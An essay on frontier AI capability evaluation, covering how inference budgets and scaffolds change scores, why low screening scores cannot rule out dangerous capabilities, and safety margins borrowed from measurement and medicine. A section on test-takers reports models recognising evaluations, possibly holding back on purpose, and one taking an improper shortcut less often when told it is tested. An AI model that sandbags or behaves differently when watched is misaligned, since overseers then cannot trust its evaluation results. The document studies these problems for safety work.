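*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Security Institute, is the fullest recent measurement of how effort changes scores. It covers up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The institute ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on the five main benchmarks. For the two cybersecurity benchmarks, it reused earlier results from ten models on one and five on the other.

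The method was deliberately simple. Each model got a much larger token allowance than usual and ran each task ten times on the main benchmarks and five times on the cybersecurity ones. When a run exceeded the model's context window, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs on the main benchmarks, the software reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it only confirmed receipt. A second model ended the run if three answers in a row were essentially the same.

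| Benchmark | Typical published budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
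| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the software benchmarks had less room to rise because testers already give models large budgets for them. On SWE-Bench Pro, the largest budget was less than twice the usual one. That does not explain HealthBench, where 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The two large gains varied widely between models. The FrontierMath set also had only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is between one and two problems.

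The cybersecurity results are the most relevant to dangerous capabilities. On a set of 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Of the other two, one seemed too weak to benefit and the other had already completed most of the steps. Some of these gains may have been small, because a model counted as still improving if it gained as little as one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. Even so, the tests did not reach the limit of what the models could do.

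#### Newer models

A fixed budget can increasingly understate what models can do as they advance. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. McFadyen and colleagues compared models task by task to find out why. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks, often harder ones, and solved tasks more reliably on most of the benchmarks. They used fewer tokens per solution on only four.

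In an invented example, an older model scores 20% with a small budget and 22% with a large one, and a newer model scores 25% and 45%. A developer that uses only the small budget sees an advance of five points instead of 23. If it also keeps the same test and cutoff, its screen becomes less sensitive with each generation of models. Clearing a model by comparing it with a stronger one has the same weakness, because a small budget makes the two look more alike than they are.

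Only some forms of extra effort help newer models more. When McFadyen and colleagues split a budget into ten short independent runs and counted the best result, newer models gained less than older ones on all five main benchmarks. For a few of the newest models, one long run worked better than ten short ones.

#### Repeated answers

Letting models submit more than one answer raised success rates by 6 to 17 points, with the smallest gain on FrontierMath and the largest on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the software indicated whether an answer was correct and 9 when it did not.

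Some of these gains are easier to get in a test than in practice, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. A novice with ten plausible laboratory plans may have no safe way to find out which one works, whereas someone trying to break into a computer usually knows at once whether an attempt has worked. Feedback on each attempt is therefore a realistic condition for many cybersecurity tests but a doubtful one for much of biology.

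#### Would a level curve be a standard?

Physiologists recognise a person's maximum heart rate partly because it stops rising as the exercise gets harder. AI testers could similarly treat their elicitation effort as adequate once a larger budget no longer raises the score. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets, which would let readers see whether the scores had levelled off.

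HealthBench shows the limits of this idea. Every model's curve had levelled off within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens, but splitting the largest budget into ten separate runs and counting the best one raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. Repeated runs may therefore still help after longer runs have stopped helping. The whole study also used a single simple set-up, so its results are a lower bound on what more elaborate methods would elicit.

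### The software around the model

The choice of scaffolding can matter as much as the budget. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, gave five models the same 139 tasks, such as finding facts on the web or in a document, with three scaffolds. In the simplest, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second, it plans first and then carries out the plan. In the third, the same model takes the separate roles of planner, worker and reviewer.

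On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the simplest scaffold and 84% with the three roles. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds were only 4 points apart on the easier tasks and 6 on the harder ones. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most on the harder tasks. The prediction that planning first would help with tasks involving files was also wrong.

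The 28-point gap for Opus excludes runs spoiled by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different web browser and no text editor, so the tools may explain part of the gap. This makes little practical difference to a developer, because a poor choice of tools hides a capability just as a poor plan of work does.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with about 60,000 tests of six models on bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusals. Two of its three scaffolds lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 points each. The third lowered it by 7.3 points, apparently because it often dropped the multiple-choice options when it split questions into parts. This result does not contradict Starace's, because the tests measured how safely models behave rather than what they can do.

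The averages also hide large differences between models. With the third scaffold, Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse on the flattery questions and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. An average over six models gives little guidance to a developer who has to decide about one. Running a second scaffold on at least some of the tasks would show whether that model's score depends heavily on the first scaffold.

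### Test-takers who may hold back

So far, the tester has been the one making too little effort. A person taking a test can also do badly on purpose. Neuropsychologists, who test memory and reasoning after head injuries, have long had to allow for this, because someone claiming compensation may gain from a low score.

Neuropsychologists therefore include validity checks, tasks that look difficult but that most people with real memory problems can do. In a typical check, the patient sees 50 pictures, then 50 pairs of pictures, and picks the one in each pair that was in the original set. Somebody who remembers nothing will get about 25 right by guessing and has a 3% chance of getting 18 or fewer. A score well below 18 suggests that the patient recognised the right answers and avoided them.

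Most failed checks are less extreme. They show that the patient's other scores may be too low, but not why, since pain or tiredness can have the same effect as faking. The psychologist then avoids drawing conclusions from the low scores, as a cardiologist does when a patient stops walking too soon.

AI testers can look for scores below the guessing level on multiple-choice questions. They can't do this when the task is to write a working attack on a browser, because that task has no guessing level and a deliberate failure looks like any other. The checks used on people also rest on studies of many patients with known injuries, which show how well people with real impairments usually do. Nobody has a comparable group of models known to be performing as well as they can. Models' abilities are also uneven, so a model that fails an easy task may simply be bad at it.

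#### How often models recognise tests

A model could hold back selectively only if it could tell a test from real use, and current models often can. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of 413 records of tests and 333 of real use and asked which were which. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest model did best in each of the three companies' model families.

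Asking models whether they are being tested measures what they can recognise when prompted, but they may not consider the question otherwise. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested in its experiments. It treats that rate as a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which the two varied independently, and other work in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual.

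Newer models may react more to being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which come from automated audits of its behaviour and from tools that read its internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings showed a link between an awareness of being tested and a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

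In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into an improper shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the task was part of a benchmark. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the comparison covers a single task, so peralice calls it very tentative.

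In that experiment the model behaved better when it recognised that it was being tested, which is different from hiding an ability. None of these studies found a model concealing a dangerous capability. But they show that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so testers cannot assume that the results show its full ability.

AI testers have one advantage over neuropsychologists in that they can intervene inside the test-taker. In an experiment described in *A Calibrated Instrument*, researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. Such adjustments require access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

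*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as intended, because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A heart clinic would record a comparable test as "non-diagnostic".

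## Whether a low screening score can rule a capability out

A cardiologist who sees a normal ECG from a patient who stopped walking after two minutes will usually order another test. A developer with a low automated score may need to do the same, but it has no target heart rate to show whether the model was working hard enough. The argument against relying on cheap screens has four steps:

1. A negative result is informative only if the test would probably have been positive had the capability been there.
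2. Cheap screens use little elicitation effort.
3. After the release, users may apply more effort and better tools.
4. A low score therefore does not separate a model that lacks the capability from one whose testers failed to bring it out.

### How much a negative result tells

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability, and its screen has a specificity of 0.90. If the screen's sensitivity is 0.80, a low score reduces the chance to 2.4%. If weak elicitation has cut the sensitivity to 0.20, a low score reduces it only to 9%, so the developer has learned almost nothing.

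A low score is still weak evidence against the capability. A developer that considers the two sensitivities equally likely should use their average, 0.50, and a low score then reduces the probability that the model has the capability from 10% to 5.8%. That is a real reduction, but it is far from enough to rule the capability out.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, put the point more strongly in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that testing can show that a model has at least a certain level of capability but can't set an upper limit, however often the model fails, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have elicited everything it can do. They think this limitation applies to any method that judges models by their observed behaviour.

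OpenAI accepts much of this. Its Preparedness Framework describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, because tools and methods keep improving. OpenAI commits to allowing for this uncertainty and to reassessing its evaluations as methods change. Yet the framework also lets OpenAI's advisory group take no further action when scores fall below the indicative thresholds. These positions are compatible only if the thresholds are low enough to allow for capabilities the tests failed to bring out.

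### Whether cheap screens have to be weak

A screen is cheap mainly because it needs no experts, and giving it a large computing budget doesn't change that. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' written safety policies. One criterion was whether a company justified its elicitation methods as matching what attackers could do. OpenAI scored 90% on this criterion, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and five companies zero. These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, which may differ from what their testers do. Still, they show that some companies intend their screens to be demanding.

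A larger token budget does reveal more capability in many fields. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its short cybersecurity tasks only once the budget reached 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks needed as many as 50 million. On TerminalBench, the set of command-line tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. The tiny gain mentioned earlier for this benchmark came from increasing a budget that was already much larger.

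The best objection to the second step is that some tasks gain almost nothing from more effort. HealthBench was one example, and *SkillGenBench* (2026) is another. In its 187 tasks, a model writes reusable instructions, called skills, and an AI agent then carries them out. The success rate rose steeply until the model had 16,000 to 24,000 tokens for writing the instructions, flattened between 32,000 and 64,000, and barely changed at 128,000. The best models levelled off at about 18% to 20%. A developer that saw such a curve could reasonably say that testing with a small budget had not missed much.

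But a curve can level off with more of one kind of effort even though another kind would still raise scores. *SkillGenBench* varied only the budget for writing instructions and used the same agent to carry them out. A better agent might have raised every point on the curve.

A small increase in effort can also fail where a larger one succeeds. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested scaffolds that call the same model several times and merge its answers. Four versions that made five to seven calls per problem did no better than a single call, within the margin of error. A version that made 40 calls, using about 1.4 million tokens per problem, did clearly better. A tester who tried only the smaller versions might have concluded that extra calls don't help.

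### What users can add after release

The third step is weaker for models that run only on the developer's own computers, because outside users may have fewer means of elicitation than the testers. Testers can use a version that does not refuse, or train the model further on the dangerous task, while the public gets a monitored service. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle determine the risk of misuse under these conditions, as long as the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities.

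That advantage depends on keeping the weights secret. Anyone who downloads or steals them can train the model further. OpenAI's framework calls for such training during the tests if the company plans to release the weights. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that testers could match a government that has specialists and a large budget, partly because outsiders don't know how capable such a government is.

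Users also have years with a model, during which other people invent better tools, while a tester may have only days. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from cybersecurity. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. Anyone who had relied on the first result would have badly underestimated a model already in public use.

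Testers can respond by measuring the gap between scores under light and heavy elicitation. Starace cites a comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. A developer that knows the usual gap can adjust a light-elicitation score to account for it.

However, the correction is only as good as the heavier effort. The 29-point difference is the gap between two particular set-ups and excludes any further gain from a better one, so a measured gap is a lower bound on the real one.

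A developer can also retest a model as tools improve. Microsoft promises in its policy to re-evaluate models at least every six months to check for progress in such methods, according to Stelling and colleagues. But seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on how they account for improvements made after training. Retesting is also of little use once a model's weights are public, because the developer cannot recall the model.

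### Failing an easier task

The strongest reply to the argument's conclusion is that a tester can rule out a dangerous capability without trying to elicit it. If the dangerous task requires an easier one that the model cannot do, the model cannot do the dangerous one either. A model that can't write a working ten-line program will not write a sophisticated computer virus. Easy tasks also need less elicitation, so a failure on one is harder to blame on a small budget.

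OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, although a good score on them does not establish that it has. Doing well on such a test is meant to be necessary for having the dangerous capability, but it need not be sufficient.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls the easier task a proxy. Its assumption of proxy validity, which this kind of screening depends on, is that a model that fails the proxy cannot succeed at the dangerous task. An unexpected second route to the dangerous result would break the assumption. This happened in OpenAI's browser test, when Astra broke in using a flaw it remembered instead of the one it had been given. A tester who treated exploiting the given flaw as a prerequisite for breaking in would have wrongly concluded that Astra could not break in.

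A rough calculation shows how much a second route matters. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance that a model has the dangerous capability, and that 60% of models without it fail the easier task. If every dangerous model can do the easier task, and the test detects this 98% of the time, a failure lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 0.4%. If instead one dangerous model in five has the capability without the easier skill, a failure lowers the chance only to 3.8%. Better elicitation on the easier task would hardly improve that figure, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from models that use the other route.

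Whether a second route is plausible depends on who would cause the harm. Barnett and Thiergart think testers might be able to justify a proxy for misuse by people if they understand the possible attack methods as well as the attackers do. They see no way at present to justify one for a model acting on its own, since the model might use a method no human would think of.

In their other paper, they also point out that models can learn from material in the conversation, so a model that narrowly fails each part of a task may pick up the missing skills while working on the whole task. A narrow failure is therefore much weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability than a complete failure. A developer that wants to rule out a capability this way should choose tasks far easier than the dangerous one and look for failures that persist with generous help.

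The reply therefore works for small, weak models, where failing an easy task can rule out far more advanced abilities. Ruling out abilities in frontier models is much harder, because they rarely fail easy tasks, and a task hard enough for them to fail may no longer be a true prerequisite. For instance, Astra scored below the indicative threshold on OpenAI's test of published laboratory protocols, but OpenAI treated it as High in biology because of other tests.

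### A model in which test results are lower bounds

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which test results give a lower bound on an AI system's danger. It places dangerous abilities on a single scale, from harmless to most severe, and assumes that testers have tests for every level. The estimate of a system's danger is the highest level that any test detects. A test above the system's true level always comes out negative, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

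Now suppose that a developer has set a capability threshold on this scale and a model has passed it by a distance d. The developer notices only if some test between the threshold and the model's true level comes out positive. Let k be the sensitivity of the tests, meaning the rate at which they detect danger per unit of the scale. It is a rate, so unlike ordinary sensitivity it can exceed 1. Over a very short stretch of length h, the chance of a detection is about k × h. Missing the crossing means getting no detection in any of the d ÷ h stretches, which has a probability of about (1 − kh)^(d/h). As the stretches get shorter, this approaches

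P(miss) = exp(−k × d).

With k = 2 and d = 0.5, the chance of missing the crossing is exp(−1), or 37%. Bova and colleagues give examples on a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5, and compare a sensitive set of tests with one that is a quarter as sensitive.

| Distance past the threshold | Chance of a miss, k = 2 | Chance of a miss, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 78% |
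| 1 | 14% | 61% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.005% | 8% |

Even good tests will always miss a model exactly at the threshold, because no test above the model's level can detect anything. Better tests do shorten the delay before the developer notices. If danger rises by one unit per period, the average delay is half a period with the sensitive tests and about one and a half periods with the less sensitive ones.

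The tests also have to cover the right levels. Bova and colleagues considered a case where testers had few tests above level 6, so that k fell to 0.1 there. The weaker set of tests would then have a 40% chance of never detecting that a model had passed the threshold, even when the model reached the top of the scale. If the threshold were in the poorly tested range, that chance would exceed 80% for both sets.

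#### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that failing one test doesn't change the chance of failing another. An inadequate budget breaks this assumption because it can make a model fail every test, as in the earlier example of four evaluations. If one model in ten needs a larger budget than the testers allow, and the others face tests with k = 2, the chance of a miss at a distance of 2 is about 12% instead of 1.8%. It never falls below 10% however dangerous the models become, whereas under the original formula it is close to zero for a sufficiently dangerous model.

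Bova and colleagues also leave out false alarms, and they put all danger on one scale, though a model may be strong in one respect and weak in another. They discuss models that underperform on purpose but do not include this behavior in the formula. Nobody knows the value of k for real tests, and Bova and colleagues found it too difficult to estimate from published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research. A developer needs an upper bound to rule a capability out, but they left the corresponding model of an upper bound for later work.

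The formula can still help decide how early to sound an alarm. Suppose the developer sets an alert level some distance m below the threshold and wants a 95% chance that a model at the threshold has triggered it. The chance of a miss is exp(−k × m), which falls to 5% when m is about 3 ÷ k. With k = 2, the alert level has to be 1.5 units below the threshold. With a weaker test, where k = 0.5, it has to be 6 units below. If the threshold is at 5, that is off the bottom of the scale, so a test this weak leaves no workable alert level.

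### Safety margins in measurement and medicine

The main reply to the argument against screening tests is that, although they understate what models can do, the cutoff can be set to allow for this. Other fields have long made similar adjustments.

Measurement scientists call this allowance a guard band. Because instruments are slightly inaccurate, a laboratory checking whether something exceeds a limit sets its decision point away from that limit. The World Anti-Doping Agency's limit for the main breakdown product of cannabis in urine is 150 nanograms per millilitre, but a laboratory reports a violation only above 180. The difference protects athletes from being accused because of a measurement error.

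If errors follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, only 5% of them exceed 1.645 standard deviations in a given direction. A guard band of that width therefore limits wrong decisions in that direction to about 5%, even for a sample exactly at the limit. Anti-doping laboratories raise the decision point to avoid false accusations, while a developer worried about missing a capability would lower it.

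A capability score needs a wider guard band than an ordinary instrument's reading does. A well-calibrated instrument reads too high as often as too low, so its guard band only has to cover the spread of the errors. Weak elicitation nearly always makes the score too low, so the developer also has to add the average shortfall to the guard band.

#### A low first cutoff in newborn screening

Screening for cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs and digestion, shows how a programme can use a very low cutoff. A nurse collects a few drops of blood from a newborn's heel, and the laboratory first measures trypsinogen, a protein from the pancreas that is usually raised in babies with the disease. Many healthy babies also have high levels, so reporting every positive result from this test alone would needlessly alarm many families.

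Some American states, including Massachusetts, have therefore used a second test on the same blood spot. The laboratory tests the samples with the highest trypsinogen levels, about the top 5%, for common variants in the gene that causes cystic fibrosis. About one American newborn in 4,000 has the disease, so of 100,000 babies, about 5,000 get the gene test to find about 25 with the disease. Most of the 5,000 families never hear about the gene test, because it finds nothing and the baby doesn't have to come back for it. Babies with a variant then get a sweat test, the standard way to confirm the disease.

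The middle step, the gene test, makes the low cutoff acceptable because it adds some laboratory work but requires nothing from the family. It cannot help a baby who has the disease but a normal trypsinogen level, since the laboratory never runs the gene test on that baby's sample.

AI developers could add a similar middle step. Models that scored above a low cutoff would retake the same automated tests with a larger budget and better scaffolding, and experts would test only those that scored high again. A developer with ten models a year might do better to use the larger budget for all of them from the start, and would then need a margin only for effort beyond that budget.

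### An AI margin in numbers

Suppose that a developer considers a model dangerous if it would score 60% on some test with a large budget, but screens models with a small one. On the two benchmarks where larger budgets helped most, the AI Security Institute measured average gains of about 12 points. Suppose also that gains vary between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is an assumed figure. For a 95% chance of catching a model exactly at the threshold,

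margin = average gain + 1.645 × spread = 12 + 1.645 × 10 = 28.5 points.

Rounded up, the margin is 29 points, so the developer should refer any model that scores above 31%.

The lower cutoff produces more false alarms. A model that would score 45% with the large budget, well short of the threshold, has a 58% chance of scoring above 31% with the small one. How serious each of the two errors is should determine whether that rate is acceptable and whether 95% is the right level of protection. Protection of 99% would require a margin of about 35 points and a cutoff of about 25%.

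The 95% applies to models at the threshold. The chance that a low-scoring model is safe still depends on the base rate.

A 29-point margin does not suit every test. OpenAI's indicative threshold for the virology questions is 31%, so the cutoff would be 2%, which practically any current model would exceed. OpenAI tests with stronger elicitation than the small budget in this example allows, so it needs a smaller margin, but it has not published one in points.

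#### What the spread measures

The calculation works only if the spread describes how much the gain differs from one model to another on that test. A published figure may be something else, such as the standard error, which measures how precisely researchers know the average gain. With six models and a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is about 4 points. A developer that used it by mistake would calculate a margin of 19 points and a cutoff of 41%. About a quarter of models exactly at the threshold, instead of 5%, would then score too low for referral.

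Even the right kind of spread is uncertain when estimated from so few models. If both the average and the standard deviation come from six models, the usual statistical correction raises the margin from 28.5 to about 34 points and lowers the cutoff to 26%. One of the two benchmarks had only 12 problems, so part of the variation between models may reflect which problems the researchers chose.

Averaging over different benchmarks would also be a mistake. The average gain across all five main benchmarks in the institute's study was only 5 points, because scores on three of them barely rose. The benchmarks' average gains have a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the same formula gives a margin of 15 points. That margin is too small for a test like the two with large gains and unnecessarily large for one like HealthBench.

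#### Why past gaps may not limit future ones

A margin based on past models assumes that the next model will resemble them. Newer models tend to gain more from a larger budget, so a margin based on last year's average gain may be too small for this year's models.

The margin also depends on the attacker's budget. AISI found that success on its cybersecurity tasks rose by about the same number of points each time the budget doubled, though it cautions that its samples are too small to estimate the success rates precisely. If the same pattern held for a test on which a tenfold increase added 12 points, an attacker with a hundred times the tester's budget would gain about 24. With the same spread, the margin would grow from 29 to about 41 points.

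New methods are even harder to allow for. The hypothetical rule, with a threshold of 60% and a cutoff of 31%, would have worked in only one of the two cases of heavier elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with light elicitation, two points above the cutoff, so the rule would have referred it, and it reached 62.2% with heavier elicitation. GPT-4 Turbo scored 5%, so the rule would have cleared it, but a better scaffold later raised its score to 71%. No margin based on typical gains would have covered a rise of 66 points.

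The GPT-4 Turbo result probably reflects an unusually bad first set-up, but a developer with such a set-up won't know it at the time. The normal distribution is also a poor guide to such failures, because a missing tool can hide nearly all of an ability at once. Very large gaps may therefore be far more common than the average and spread would imply. A margin protects against ordinary under-elicitation, but a developer needs other checks, such as trying a quite different scaffold, to find a set-up that does not work at all.

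### Margins in developers' policies

Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly. Developers have used two kinds of margin. One sets the warning sign far enough below the dangerous capability that training can continue safely until the next evaluation. The other allows for capabilities that the current evaluation may have failed to bring out.

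Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic planned to evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better algorithms. The policy set a "safety buffer" of a sixfold increase, so that a model that fell just short of the warning sign at one evaluation would still be below the danger level at the next. Google DeepMind's first policy also used a safety buffer. Both companies have since replaced these versions.

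| Policy | Allowance | Stated size | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) | Buffer between warning sign and danger | Sixfold in effective compute | Replaced |
| Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) | Buffer between warning sign and danger | Not stated in test points | Replaced |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (2025) | Treats results as a lower bound and allows for uncertainty | None | In force, rewrite promised |
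| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | "Appropriate safety margins" | None | In force |

Barnett and Thiergart criticise the buffer for growth because it assumes that warning signs appear well before the danger. The interval may be shorter than the developer expects, so that a model passes both levels between two evaluations. The warning sign and the dangerous capability may also appear together if both depend on some third ability. A better elicitation method could also raise performance on the easy and the dangerous tasks at once. A sixfold buffer in training effort would not help in that case, because the improvement requires no further training.

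OpenAI currently sets its safety margin by judgement. The example it gives is its policy of being cautious about capabilities it cannot rule out. The European code of practice also requires a safety margin and mentions under-elicitation as one of the uncertainties to allow for, but it leaves the size of the margin to the developer.

Judgement has worked at least once. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, it paused any internal work with the model if that work did not yet meet stricter security rules. The extra protection began more than three weeks before OpenAI confirmed the capability.

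But Astra's early results were strong, and strong results make people cautious. A model with an unremarkable score and a large hidden ability is a harder case, because nothing prompts the advisory group to ask whether it can rule the capability out. A margin in points, fixed before the test, would require the group to ask this about any model above the lower cutoff. Outsiders could also check whether the developer had applied the margin, and whether later users had uncovered gaps larger than the margin allowed for.
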